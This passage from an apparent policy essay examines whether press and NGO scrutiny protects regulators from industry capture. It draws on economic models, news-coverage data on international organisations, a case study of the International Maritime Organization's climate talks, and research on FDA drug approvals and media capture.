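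Suppose there are two ways to find proof, such as an audit of the accounts and an inspection of the equipment. If one regulator does both, the government must pay the reward whenever either method succeeds. If one regulator does the audit and another does the inspection, each must decide whether to take a bribe without knowing what the other has found. When both have proof, bribing one achieves nothing, since the other will report its own proof. The government therefore has to outbid the company only in cases where exactly one regulator has proof.

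How much separation saves depends on how often both methods find proof. If each independently finds proof half the time, at least one succeeds in 75 per cent of cases and exactly one succeeds in 50 per cent, so separation cuts the expected cost of preventing capture by a third. If each succeeds nine times out of ten, the figures are 99 per cent and 18 per cent, and the cost falls by more than four-fifths. If each succeeds only one time in ten, the figures are 19 per cent and 18 per cent, and the cost falls by about 5 per cent.

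The argument therefore supports having several regulators only when they can discover the same secret. If two laboratories test the same car seat, a manufacturer who pays one to hide a failure still has to worry about the other. The argument would not apply to a network in which one body tests the seats and another approves the labels, because neither can contradict the other. Many dispersed networks divide their work to avoid duplication, which removes the overlap this protection relies on.

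Laffont says the main weakness of such arguments is that they assume the regulators won't collude with each other. If the regulators coordinate before dealing with the company, preventing capture costs exactly as much as with a single regulator. Laffont adds that they can easily exchange favours because their positions are similar. Keeping each regulator partly ignorant of what the others know makes collusion harder, but regulatory networks exist largely so that officials can share information. The bank supervisors who meet in Basel, for example, could hardly agree on common standards without sharing information.

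The model also has a government above the regulators that designs their jobs and pays their rewards. National regulators in an international network have no such common employer. Laffont thinks the case for dividing regulators to prevent capture is ambiguous in general, even within one country.

### How likely does exposure have to be?

A prominent regulator is a more valuable target than an obscure one, so it needs a higher chance of exposure to be equally safe from capture. The following calculation illustrates how much higher, using invented figures.

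Suppose that capturing a central body costs a firm 10 and gives it rules worth 100. If outsiders expose the capture, the firm forfeits the 100 and loses a further 60 in fines and damage to its reputation. With p as the chance of exposure, its expected profit is:

100(1 − p) − 10 − 60p = 90 − 160p

This is positive as long as p is below 90/160, or about 56 per cent, so a watchdog that catches the firm half the time does not deter it.

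In the dispersed case, ten obscure bodies share the same authority, and capturing each one is worth 10 to the firm. The chance of exposure is only 10 per cent for each body, and if exposed, the firm gains nothing and loses 6. Its expected gain from each body, before the cost of capture, is therefore 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 6 = 8.4, so it will capture every body that costs less than 8.4 to capture.

**The cost of capture** decides whether dividing authority helps. If each small body costs 1 to capture, the firm makes 7.4 from each and 74 in all, the same as it would make from the central body with the same 10 per cent chance of exposure. Division then makes no difference, and any advantage of the central body must come from better scrutiny. But if each small body costs 10, as much as the central one, none is worth capturing. The single-target objection rests on this second case. The true cost probably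 lies between these extremes, since a firm can reuse its experts and arguments but has to get to know each body's officials separately.

A larger penalty reduces the scrutiny the central body needs. If exposure cost the firm 200 instead of 60, a 30 per cent chance of exposure would be enough to deter it. Whether the firm forfeits its gain matters even more. If the favourable rules stay in force after the scandal, the firm's expected profit is 90 − 60p, which is still 30 when exposure is certain. Publicity then cannot deter the firm unless the penalty at least matches its profit of 90.

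Capturing one small body need not be worth a tenth of the total. If a certificate from any one of the ten lets a firm sell everywhere, capturing the most lenient body is worth 100, and the firm would pay up to about 89 for it. Obscurity is then very dangerous. It is much less dangerous if a rule takes effect only when all ten agree, because the firm has to escape exposure ten times. The firm has only a 35 per cent chance of doing so, and it would pay no more than about 2.9 per body.

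The assumption that **scandals are separate** also favours the firm. If reporters who exposed one captured body always went on to investigate and expose the rest, each additional capture would put the earlier ones at risk. Even if capture cost nothing, the firm would do best to stop at four bodies, and its expected gain would be about 18 instead of 84. A network of obscure bodies could thus be fairly well protected if watchdogs treated a scandal in one as a reason to examine the others.

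**Exposure** in this calculation means that the firm pays a penalty and loses its favourable rules, so a critical headline alone does not count. It requires all five conditions for publicity to work, from outsiders noticing the body to the body changing its conduct. Even if outsiders always notice the central body, each of the other four conditions must hold about 87 per cent of the time, given that the earlier ones hold, for the overall chance of exposure to reach 56 per cent.

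## Do prominent international bodies get more public attention?

The calculation above assumes that outsiders always notice a central body. News coverage offers a rough check on that assumption. Parizek (2022), in *Media Visibility of International Organizations Worldwide*, searched 869,102 online articles from 2018 and 2019 for the names of 35 global organisations, most of them in the United Nations system.

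A later version of the study covers 40 UN bodies and 3.4 million articles available in 135 states between 2018 and 2021. The researchers drew a random tenth of the articles in GDELT, a database that tracks about 60,000 news sites, and kept only outlets whose websites ranked among the top 500 in at least one country. They checked every site by hand to remove those that weren't news outlets, and used software to translate a sample of the articles from 62 other languages into English. A program then looked for each body's name and abbreviation. The World Health Organization needed separate treatment because its abbreviation is also an English pronoun.

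In this larger sample, 4.4 per cent of articles mention at least one of the 40 bodies, which together get about as much coverage as Italy. The UN itself appears in 2.3 per cent. The World Health Organization appears in 0.89 per cent, though its share was about 0.3 per cent before the Covid-19 pandemic. The World Trade Organization, which can authorise trade sanctions against governments, appears in about 0.15 per cent, roughly the same share as Cambodia.

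Technical agencies get much less. These figures come from the earlier, pre-pandemic sample:

| Body | Articles that mention it | Roughly one article in |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | 23,700 | 37 |
| International Monetary Fund | 4,432 | 196 |
| World Trade Organization | 1,497 | 581 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | 525 | 1,655 |
| International Telecommunication Union | 222 | 3,915 |
| International Civil Aviation Organization | 147 | 5,912 |
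| International Maritime Organization | 147 at most | 5,912 or more |

Parizek lists only the top twenty, and the International Maritime Organization is not among them, so its exact figure is unknown. Each of the last four bodies is the main global organisation for its subject, so being the central body in a field evidently does not make an agency famous. The sample contains no networks such as the Basel Committee, so we cannot tell from it whether networks get even less coverage, though they may well do.

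### What makes a body newsworthy

Parizek's explanation is that most international organisations are too abstract and distant to interest news audiences, except where people can see them at work. For example, a World Bank loan for a road is local news in the country where the road is built. In the larger study, UN bodies appear in about 7 per cent of articles in the least developed countries and about 4 per cent in the most developed, after adjusting for media outlet and the size of the economy. Coverage is not higher in democracies or in countries that depend more on the world economy, although both might seem to have more reason to follow these bodies.

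The pattern disappears for the World Trade Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which run few development projects and get about equally little coverage in rich and poor countries. It also disappeared for the World Health Organization (WHO) once the pandemic made its advice relevant everywhere. In March and April 2020, the WHO appeared in 3.3 per cent of articles, twice the UN's share, although its formal powers had not changed.

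Powerful organisations do attract more attention to some extent, as a defender of central bodies might expect given that their decisions matter more. In the conference paper, Parizek scores each organisation's authority by how much power states have delegated to it and how far they decide jointly. This score accounts for 37 per cent of the variation in coverage among 25 organisations, while the number of support staff outside headquarters accounts for 49 per cent among 19. When Parizek tests both together, staff numbers still predict coverage strongly, but the separate effect of authority is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Only 14 organisations have data on both, and the staff figures leave out the World Bank and the IMF, so authority may matter more than this test suggests. Still, a regulator that writes rules at one headquarters and has no field projects lacks the best predictor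 of coverage, which is staff outside headquarters.

### Mentions and scrutiny

Few people seem to retain much of what they read about these organisations. The political scientist Lisa Dellmuth and colleagues (2022) asked members of the public and people in elite positions basic questions about the UN Security Council, the IMF and the campaign group Transparency International. Among the elites, 62 per cent answered correctly, compared with 12 per cent of the public. Bardhan and Mookherjee link this kind of gap in awareness to capture. All three organisations are well known by the standards of international affairs, so people presumably know even less about a shipping or telecommunications agency.

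Mentions also vary in depth, since an article counts whether it reports a months-long investigation of an agency or only borrows one of its statistics. Parizek (2023), in *Media Reporting on International Organizations*, trained a language model to sort 94,081 mentions by subject. About 34 per cent concerned central politics, which covers both decisions at headquarters and references to international law. Another 20 per cent concerned local work and 21 per cent information or expertise, while the model could not classify the rest with enough confidence. If coverage of the civil aviation agency divided in the same way, about 50 of its 147 articles would concern central politics, and some of those would only cite a treaty.

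The counts probably also miss some close scrutiny. Sampling only popular websites makes sense for measuring what the public sees, but it likely excludes most trade papers and specialist newsletters. An agency could therefore have a handful of expert critics and almost no measured visibility. Another could be highly visible but face little scrutiny, if newspapers quote its forecasts without examining how it reached them.

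Some evidence suggests that visible organisations behave differently. Parizek and Stephen (2021), in *The Increasing Representativeness of International Organizations' Secretariats*, found that between 1997 and 2015 the staff of UN bodies became more representative of the world's population, mainly at the expense of powerful states. The shift was particularly strong in large, highly visible organisations. The organisations' size might explain part of this. Staff nationality is also much easier for outsiders to check than favours hidden in technical standards.

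### A central body with few watchers

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has wide authority but receives little public attention. Prehn (2025) explains that a majority of its member states can adopt binding rules, which countries may then enforce even against ships from states that opposed them. In 1997 the Kyoto Protocol gave the IMO the job of limiting greenhouse gases from shipping, which now produces about 3 per cent of the world's emissions. The IMO did not adopt an initial climate strategy until April 2018.

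As governments met to negotiate that strategy, Transparency International (2018) published the first findings of a study of how the IMO makes decisions. The IMO was fairly open about its administration, and anyone could look up its conventions, its rules of procedure and the powers of its committees. But its meeting reports did not normally record which delegate had argued for what, and journalists could not name speakers in open plenary sessions of its assembly without their consent. As a result, citizens could not find out whether their own government had tried to weaken the rules.

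Some delegates came from industry. At a meeting of the environment committee in July 2017, eight of the twelve people representing the Marshall Islands worked for International Registries, the private company that runs the country's ship registry. Brazil's delegation included five advisers from Vale, a mining company with substantial shipping interests. The IMO had no code of conduct for delegates and did not require them to declare conflicts of interest publicly.

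In *Corporate Capture of the IMO* (2017), InfluenceMap, a group that tracks corporate lobbying on climate policy, accused the shipping industry of aggressively obstructing action on emissions. It calculated that 31 per cent of the countries at that committee's latest meeting had business interests in their delegations. According to gCaptain, a shipping news site, InfluenceMap found no other UN agency in its comparison where companies attended committee meetings as formal representatives of states. Kitack Lim, then the IMO's secretary-general, replied that the make-up of a delegation was "entirely a matter for the countries themselves", according to Ships & Ports.

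Campaigners also had seats at the IMO, but far fewer than industry. Across the latest meetings of the IMO's five committees, Transparency International counted 312 representatives of trade associations, 101 from labour organisations and 64 from civil society. Even with only one forum to follow, campaigners were outnumbered by industry representatives almost five to one. Groups with observer status also had to support the IMO's activities, and risked expulsion if they criticised it too strongly.

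By Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, this shows that companies had the opportunity and probably the intention to influence policy, but not how much they changed it. Nor can a country's position be safely guessed from its list of delegates. The Marshall Islands government and the company that ran its registry evidently did not always want the same thing. By 2021 the government was calling for a robust carbon tax on ship fuel, and Climate Home News described it as isolated in its struggle against powerful interests. Five years later the Marshall Islands Registry joined a coalition asking governments to consider alternatives to the IMO's planned carbon-pricing rules, according to Infomarine's *Coalition representing half the world's fleet calls for consensus*.

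### The investigations

In the same Climate Home News article, a reporter writes that most journalists in the IMO's press gallery worked for trade papers, whose readers mainly wanted to know what new rules would cost them. One or two specialist environmental reporters might attend a climate debate, but major news outlets were "nowhere to be seen". The reporter's coverage had led to a two-year ban from the IMO. The trade reporters may have understood the regulations better than other journalists did, but their readers were largely the firms the regulations would restrain.

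Larger outlets began covering the agency in 2021. In May, a group of investigative journalists released *Black Trail*, a documentary that included hidden-camera footage of the secretary-general, according to gCaptain's *A Club for Old Sailors?*. In June, Matt Apuzzo and Sarah Hurtes published a long investigation in the *New York Times*. It opens with a Saudi diplomat complaining during a climate meeting that a colleague was posting the proceedings on Twitter. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Tasked to Fight Climate Change, Secretive U.N. Agency Does the Opposite* includes this opening.

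It is hard to say how much this scrutiny achieved. The 2018 strategy aimed to cut shipping emissions by at least half from 2008 levels by 2050, and in 2023 governments replaced that goal with net zero by or around 2050. Both changes followed bursts of criticism. But when Transparency International published its findings, the IMO already had a road map that scheduled an initial strategy for 2018 and a final one for 2023. Critics therefore did not determine when the IMO acted, though they may have made the targets more ambitious. Governments were also under pressure from the Paris Agreement and their own climate policies.

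The effect on procedure is easier to trace. After the study appeared, the IMO set up a working group on reforming its governance. Six member states, including Britain and the United States, then warned in a formal submission that giving the public more access to information "could lead to outside influence", according to Transparency International's *Obstacles to reform at UN shipping agency threaten climate goals* (2018). Britain and the United States both have an active press, yet they resisted the kind of influence that watchdogs are meant to have. This weakens the hope that national accountability will carry over to an international body.

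Climate Home News' *Dozens of oil & industry lobbyists attended secretive shipping emissions talks* found ten oil and gas lobbyists and more than 50 shipping industry employees on the list of participants for a set of climate talks closed to the press and public. Journalists could identify the participants from the list but could not hear what they said.

### The fight over the net-zero framework

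In April 2025 the IMO approved a draft of its most ambitious climate measure, the net-zero framework. Ships would have to reduce the greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy in their fuel to meet two levels of target, which tightened over time. Ships that missed the targets would buy "remedial units", priced according to how far they fell short. The money would go into a fund to help developing countries clean up their shipping.

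Formal adoption was due that October, but a group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked it, and member states voted to adjourn the session for a year. Pacific Environment's *Climate headwinds at the IMO*, a campaigner's account of the week, describes the American delegation celebrating in a pub that evening.

Industry was divided. In April 2026, seven associations representing the global commercial fleet jointly backed the IMO as their global regulator and stressed that governments needed to agree on a way forward (BIMCO, *Industry united in support of IMO as its global regulator*, 2026). The coalition that asked for alternatives to the framework included the three largest open registries, which accept ships from owners of any nationality. Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* that the framework survived another round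 of talks in September largely intact, despite pressure from the United States and several oil producers.

The IMO never held the postponed vote. On 30 November it extended its regular committee meeting into 4 December, the day reserved for the vote, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). At the end of the meeting, the committee approved an outline for a new text. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports that the rules would now take effect in 2029, two years later than planned, and that the first compliance period would start in 2030.

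The outline is also weaker. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), it replaces the two levels of target with one, which would split into two at an unspecified date, and it leaves the new targets blank. It also adds an option, based on a proposal from a group including Saudi Arabia and Iraq, for companies to invest in clean-shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. Because those investments could earn a return, a company might profit from missing its target.

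By this time the IMO had a much wider audience than the one Climate Home News described in 2021. Parizek's data end that year, so they don't measure how much coverage grew afterwards. But Xinhua, a general news agency, was questioning the secretary-general at press conferences, and Carbon Brief saw the compromise text and published a competent analysis of its weaknesses during the week of the talks. Outsiders also knew which governments were responsible for the decision, which would have been much harder to learn from the IMO's own records in 2018.

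None of this was enough to save the framework, although most countries supported its core design, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). A likely reason is that the main opponents were not hiding their position. Exposure threatens an official who has secretly done a company a favour much more than a government that opposes carbon pricing openly and expects its supporters at home to approve. People in the countries that would suffer most from delay, such as low-lying Pacific islands, have no vote in American elections and no say over who governs Saudi Arabia.

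The current secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, gave reporters another explanation for the lack of a vote. He said member states were looking for a compromise, and that forcing a decision could make it harder for them to cooperate later on the guidelines and certification the rules would need. His concern is reasonable, since a carbon price that major states refuse to implement might achieve little. But avoiding a vote for this reason also gives a determined minority considerable power, and more press coverage does not reduce that power unless it changes the minority's mind.

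The delay is therefore poor evidence that industry captured the IMO. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, said it was disappointed that governments had not reached a final agreement. The states that blocked the framework used their ordinary rights as members, mostly in public, to protect their own economic and political interests. People who think the framework served the world's interest can fairly say that those states steered the IMO away from its purpose, but the states dispute that carbon pricing belongs at the IMO.

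Publicity might have had more effect on the narrower problem Transparency International found, which was that company employees spoke for governments without the public's knowledge. A minister may be embarrassed to learn that a mining company helped write the country's position, and can replace the delegates without anyone else's permission. The dispute over the framework needs a remedy that influences governments. Tuvalu's foreign minister, Simon Kofe, has said island nations are willing to take their fight elsewhere, for example to the International Court of Justice.

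## Does press and NGO attention make regulators serve the public better?

The governments that blocked the shipping rules did so openly, but a firm that wants a favour from its regulator usually has more reason to avoid attention. Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business does best when the public isn't paying attention.

### Quiet politics

Culpepper studied how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulate hostile takeovers, in which an investor buys a company against its managers' wishes. Takeovers can lead to layoffs and break up long-standing bargains between managers and workers. Voters rarely think about takeover rules, so parties and legislatures mostly leave them alone, and managers have great influence over them. In the last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, he sums up his main finding that "business power goes down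 as political salience goes up".

Culpepper uses "salience" to mean how important an issue is to the average voter compared with other issues. When salience is low, managers rely on strong lobbying and on the deference of legislators and reporters to their expertise, according to *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of his book. *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, the introduction to a set of articles on Culpepper's theory, points out that governments need that expertise to understand technical subjects. Governments often leave such subjects to committees that include firms' own experts.

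Reporters who defer to industry can publicise an issue without scrutinising it. A newspaper story about the lower crash-test speed for car seats would do manufacturers little harm if the only engineer it quoted worked for one of them.

Culpepper's claim is about issues, while the case for a central body is about organisations. A famous agency can still make most of its decisions on subjects that interest almost no one, and an obscure committee may handle a subject that people suddenly care about. *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business* describes salience as socially constructed, so campaigners may be able to create it. But *Quiet politics in tumultuous times*, an article published a decade after the book, describes quiet lobbying as "alive and well" despite the rise of populism.

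Culpepper's evidence covers four countries and one type of rule, a narrow basis for a general law. Cause and effect could also be reversed, with an issue attracting public attention because business has already begun to lose. Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall (2015) made a broader comparison, examining 70 legislative proposals in the European Union. Business groups were less successful than citizen groups overall and did better when an issue provoked little conflict. This fits Culpepper's account, but business was often defending existing rules that the European Commission wanted to change, and it might have lost some of those disputes even without public attention.

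### Corruption in remote state capitals

Campante and Do (2014), in *Isolated Capital Cities, Accountability and Corruption*, asked whether American states are more corrupt when their capitals are far from most of the population, as Springfield is in Illinois, than when they are close, as Boston is in Massachusetts. This distance is a rough substitute for assigning publicity to governments at random, which nobody can do.

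For 48 states, the study calculated how far the population lived from the capital, on a scale where moving from 10 miles away to 20 counts as much as moving from 100 to 200. It compared this with federal convictions for corruption between 1976 and 2002, relative to population. A state whose capital was one standard deviation more isolated had about 0.75 of a standard deviation more corruption, after allowing for other known influences. (A standard deviation measures how much states typically differ from the average.) One standard deviation more education went with about 0.5 of a standard deviation less corruption.

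The pattern was specific to capitals and to corruption. The isolation of a state's largest city made no difference, and states with isolated capitals did not have more federal drug cases.

Corrupt politicians may have chosen remote capitals, or people may have moved away from corrupt ones. To address this, Campante and Do used the geographical centre of each state. When travel was slow, there was strong pressure to put the capital near the centre so that every region had fair access to it. The centre's location has no obvious connection with corruption, so if few people live near it, the capital is likely to be remote for reasons unrelated to the honesty of the state's politicians. This kind of isolation also went with more corruption, though the centre is only a moderately good predictor of where people live in relation to the capital.

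Newspapers may explain part of the pattern. Among 436 newspapers, those whose readers lived closer to the state capital wrote more about state politics. In a 1998 survey in California, Georgia and Illinois, an average of 66 per cent of people were able to name a candidate for governor, but those who lived farther from the capital were about 8 percentage points less likely to do so, though they were just as interested in public affairs in general. Turnout in elections for governor was also lower farther from the capital, especially when there was no federal election on the same day.

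Campante and Do's most direct evidence on capture is that an increase of one standard deviation in a US state capital's isolation went with about 30 per cent more in campaign contributions. In states with isolated capitals, property firms and their employees gave more if they were close to the capital, so distant donors were not simply paying to make up for their lack of access. Remoteness seems to have kept the public away more than lobbyists. When Americans were deciding where to put their state capitals, some had argued that a remote one would be safer from special interests, which tended to gather in big cities.

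The study does not show how much of this is due to newspapers, because distance also affects voters and donors. The evidence that isolated states have less press coverage overall is also fragile, as it loses statistical significance if South Dakota and Delaware are left out. State officials account for only about a tenth of the convictions, which also cover local and federal officials. However, more corruption probably escapes prosecution where fewer people are watching, so the true difference between states may be larger than the difference in convictions.

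International agencies are remote from almost everyone they affect, and Parizek's figures on news coverage suggest that few people follow them. Campante and Do's results are therefore a reason to worry about moving regulation to an international agency, unless the agency is prominent enough to make up for the distance.

### Muckrakers and Congress

Stigler's voters had little to gain from studying the oil quota, a position the political economist Anthony Downs called rational ignorance. In *Media versus Special Interests*, Dyck, Moss and Zingales (2013) argue that commercial media can partly solve this problem by combining news with entertainment. A reader buys a magazine for a gripping story about a crooked company and incidentally learns something about regulation.

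Dyck and colleagues studied the muckraking magazines of the early twentieth century, which specialised in exposing misconduct by businesses and politicians. They found that the magazines influenced how members of the House and Senate voted on regulatory issues. These votes are stronger evidence of influence than readers' anger, because members of Congress had to take a public position that an industry might dislike. But reform-minded people are more likely both to buy such magazines and to elect reformers, and it is difficult to separate the magazines' influence completely from readers' existing views in historical data. Dyck and colleagues call the media only a partial counterbalance to small, well-organised groups.

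A vote for regulation may also serve somebody other than the public. In *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, Law and Libecap (2004) conclude that three influences played a part in the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, one of the best-known laws of the muckraking period. Reformers wanted to reduce uncertainty about the quality of food and medicine, some producers wanted to put their competitors at a disadvantage, and federal officials and muckraking journalists manipulated information to build support. The producers did not need to keep the public uninformed, because an alarmed public was asking for the law they wanted.

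### What a scandal does to public opinion

In *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee used experiments to measure how news of a scandal affects what people want from regulators. In 2020 they surveyed people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. Each participant read one mock news article, based on real ones. Some read about a scandal at a large bank, such as Wells Fargo's treatment of its customers. A control group read about the ordinary business of a company that wasn't a bank, such as Office Depot. Everyone then responded to six statements about financial regulation, including whether bankers who take excessive risks should go to jail.

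All five versions of the scandal article increased support for regulation, by 0.10 to 0.13 points on a five-point scale. This is 13 to 17 per cent of a standard deviation, roughly equivalent to one reader in every eight to ten moving up a whole point. An article that described how banks had captured regulators had about the same effect as one that covered only the misconduct. A flattering article about a bank and its chief executive had no clear effect.

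The scandal articles together had a significant effect in four countries but not in Switzerland or Britain. When Culpepper and colleagues repeated the capture version later that year with different banks, the average effect was 0.06. The effect was significant in Australia, France and Britain, but not in Switzerland, Germany or the United States. Switzerland was the only country where the capture article had no significant effect either time. The Swiss trusted big banks more than people elsewhere did, so they may have had less resentment for a scandal to build on.

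A newer experiment, reported in Culpepper, Lee and Shandler's *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (2026), also measured salience, or how much people care about an issue. Salience matters more to Culpepper's theory than opinion does, because a politician can safely ignore a voter who favours stricter rules but doesn't care much about them. In the experiment, 3,986 people in four countries read either a neutral business article or one about Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users.

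The Facebook article increased support for regulating technology companies in every country, by between 0.10 points in Britain and 0.32 in the United States. It had a larger effect on salience, as readers rated the issue's importance to them personally 0.44 points higher on average than the control group did. The share strongly in favour of regulation rose across the political spectrum, from 36 to 50 per cent among centrists and conservatives who read the article and from 53 to 63 per cent among progressives who did.

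Readers also said they were more likely to sign a petition, contact a representative or take other action. But this effect was significant only in Germany and the United States, and people who say they will act may not do so. Part of the anger may have come from reading that Facebook's owner had escaped legal liability, a detail Culpepper and colleagues included for realism.

The main limitation of both experiments is that participants could not choose what to read. Outside a survey, most people would never open an article about bank regulation, and those who did would soon read about something else. The experiments show how attention to a regulator affects opinion, but they provide little evidence about how to attract or keep that attention.

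### From anger to rules

Some scandals change the law. House Republicans opposed stricter corporate accounting rules until the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, and weeks later Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. During the debate over the Dodd–Frank reforms of 2010, senators held a hearing to question Goldman Sachs about how it had made money from the financial crisis. Culpepper and Lee, in *The Art of the Shitty Deal*, show that the hearings gave reporters a clear story centred on the bank and its chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein. Republicans then dropped their filibuster. In Australia, bank scandals led the government to appoint a Royal Commission in 2017, as Culpepper and Lee recount in *Media Frames, Partisan Identification and the Australian Banking Scandal*.

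Culpepper and Lee have since written a book, *Billionaire Backlash*, on the political power of such scandals. Grossmann (2026) interviewed them about it in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* and describes their view that this form of populism can break through a political system that has stopped working. Their examples are persuasive, but people remember these scandals partly because a law followed. Estimating how often publicity succeeds would also require a list of equally shocking scandals that led to no change.

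The legal scholar Roberta Romano objects on different grounds, arguing that American financial laws passed after a crisis are usually hurried and poorly informed, because interest groups and officials use the public's anger to push through solutions they already had. Her objection is fair, but waiting for calm means legislating when business has the most influence. One answer is for legislators to decide after a scandal that a subject needs new rules, but leave the details until there is better evidence.

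Dodd–Frank left regulators to write hundreds of detailed rules, and few of the people who were furious with Goldman Sachs followed the drafting. Quiet politics therefore returned during implementation, the stage that Mattli and Woods warned about.

### Regulators who fear complaints

Voters' anger reaches a regulator indirectly, through politicians. Regulated firms complain more directly, and officials may make some effort to avoid those complaints. Leaver tested this idea on the commissions that set electricity prices in American states.

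The model predicts that regulators who are worse at judging a company's costs will be more lenient. A capable regulator doesn't mind the threat of complaints, because her tough decisions are usually right. A less capable one is sometimes generous because a complaint about a tough decision might reveal her lack of ability to colleagues and future employers. She can't always be generous, because toughness would then become a sign of ability and she would want to imitate it.

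When fuel and other costs fall, a commission ought to review a company's prices and cut them, though the company will resist. Leaver reasoned that commissioners with longer terms would hold these reviews more often, because they worry less about their next job. A theory based on bribery predicts the opposite, since a company that bribes a commissioner with a long term gets more years of favours.

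The data supported Leaver's prediction. When a company's costs were among the lowest, commissioners with six-year terms were about 12 percentage points more likely to review its prices than those with five-year terms. When costs were among the highest, term length made no difference. An extra year in office per term was also associated with lower household prices, by about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour. Leaver puts the saving at around $20 a year for the average household, which would require annual use of about 30,000 kilowatt-hours. American homes use closer to 10,000, which would make the saving about $7.

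Another possible explanation is that commissioners with longer terms have more time to learn the job, though Leaver allowed for learning in her analysis. Her data also reject only one version of capture, in which firms buy favours and get better value from long terms. A firm that can frighten a regulator into leniency has arguably captured that regulator too, even if it pays nothing.

Criticism from consumer groups could offset this leniency. According to Leaver, longer terms also help, as does appointing fewer mid-career people who depend on their profession's good opinion. Both measures make a regulator less sensitive to criticism in general, so they would also weaken the effect of a newspaper's justified complaint.

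### Patients, reporters and drug approval

Between 1980 and 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took about two and a half years on average to review a new drug. AIDS activists, other patient groups and drug companies all protested about the delay (Olson 2002, *How Have User Fees Affected FDA*). Congress responded in 1992 with a law under which companies paid fees to fund the reviews and the FDA was expected to work faster.

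In a 2002 article, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, co-editor of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, studied how such pressure affected the review times of 450 drugs. The FDA approved a drug sooner if the disease it treated received more media coverage, and if the richest patient group for that disease had more money. The number of patient groups also affected approval times, though not in a simple way.

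In Carpenter's explanation, an agency that waits to approve a drug learns more about its safety but also faces growing criticism from people who want it. More coverage adds to that pressure, so the agency approves the drug sooner, even if it isn't doing anyone a favour. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), he described how investors, financial analysts and patient advocates begin to weigh in as a review deadline approaches, and called reputation "a very big incentive for agencies". He and two co-authors reported that year that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed their data.

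Faster approval is not necessarily worse, because people die waiting for good drugs. Before the protests, the FDA may have been too slow because it expected more blame for a harmful drug than for a late one. If so, the pressure could have offset that bias, even though it introduced another. The uneven attention is more troubling. Drugs for well-publicised diseases with wealthy charities got quicker decisions than drugs for equally serious diseases that reporters ignored.

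Another imbalance is that patients waiting for a drug know who they are and can organise, while those whom an unsafe drug would injure don't know it yet and so have no group or spokesperson. A reporter who interviews both the company and the waiting patients therefore hears only the case for approval.

Organised patients sometimes reduce the advantage that large companies have in getting drugs approved, but sometimes increase it, because large companies may be better at choosing drugs that patients will campaign for. NGO pressure therefore checks industry only where NGOs and companies disagree. Publishing what happens to people after a drug goes on sale is a partial remedy. It makes patients injured by the drug as visible as those who were waiting for it, though too late to help those already harmed.

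### Officials with an audience

Attention can distort decisions even when no interest group is involved. In "The Wrong Kind of Transparency" (2005), Andrea Prat distinguishes between seeing what an expert does and seeing the results. If people see only the action, an expert who wants to look competent may ignore her own evidence and do what people expect a competent expert to do.

Suppose 80 per cent of new car seats are safe. Half of the agency's engineers are good and always get the answer right. The other half guess, so they reject 50 per cent of seats. An outsider who sees an engineer reject a seat should put the chance that she is good at only 29 per cent, because guessers reject seats far more often. If she passes the seat, the chance is 62 per cent. A good engineer who has found a real defect therefore has a reason not to report it.

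Now suppose that an independent laboratory later tests every seat and publishes the results. An engineer who proves right has a 67 per cent chance of being good, whether she passed the seat or rejected it, while one who proves wrong has no chance. So she now does best to report what she found.

Publishing outcomes is therefore safer than publishing every opinion along the way, but it is often harder because a rule's consequences may take decades to appear. Outcomes can also be one-sided evidence. For example, crash statistics show the bad seats an agency approved but not the good ones it rejected, because nobody could buy those.

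The political scientist David Stasavage (2004) raised a different concern, that publicity can make negotiations fail. Citizens can't easily tell whether a poor deal was the best available or their representative gave in too soon. If the talks are public, a representative can show her loyalty by refusing to compromise, and if everyone does this, no deal is reached. In private she gains nothing from posturing, so agreement is easier, but citizens are less likely to find out if she was secretly working for somebody else.

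Both arguments are about officials who want to impress the public, and neither shows that secrecy is better overall. In 1993, the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee agreed to publish the transcripts of its meetings after a delay. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Prat tested the effect by comparing what members said before and after the change. They found signs of more conformity but also of better preparation, and concluded that the benefit of better preparation probably outweighed the harm from conformity.

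To guard against capture, a regulator can publish who attended a negotiation, whom they worked for, how each member voted and the evidence behind the decision, while keeping the bargaining private for a time. At the International Maritime Organization, this would have revealed the mining company's advisers in Brazil's delegation without publicizing every tentative offer. The delay makes officials harder to punish, however, because they may have left their posts by the time anyone can read what they said.

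### Captured media

In the work discussed so far, the press is biased at worst by its readers' interests. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models a government that pays the media to suppress bad news, and gives a reason to want many independent outlets.

Suppose a story would earn $1 million for a newspaper that published it alone. If there is only one newspaper, the government can buy its silence for $1 million. If there are ten, each could earn the full $1 million by breaking the story while the other nine kept quiet, so the government has to pay each of them $1 million, or $10 million in all. If one owner held all ten, the price would fall back to $1 million. The same reasoning applies to a company that wants to hide a favour it received from its regulator.

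Scrutiny of a prominent regulator is therefore harder to suppress. Dozens of outlets might cover a famous regulator, and silencing all of them would be expensive. A technical committee might have one trade newsletter that depends on the industry for subscriptions and advertising. The muckraking magazines had a similar weakness, since they sold advertising to some of the kinds of business they attacked. Historians still argue about why muckraking died out, and *Advertiser pressure and control of the news* compares two explanations, an advertising boycott and a loss of interest among readers. Under both explanations, the magazines stopped muckraking when it was no longer profitable.

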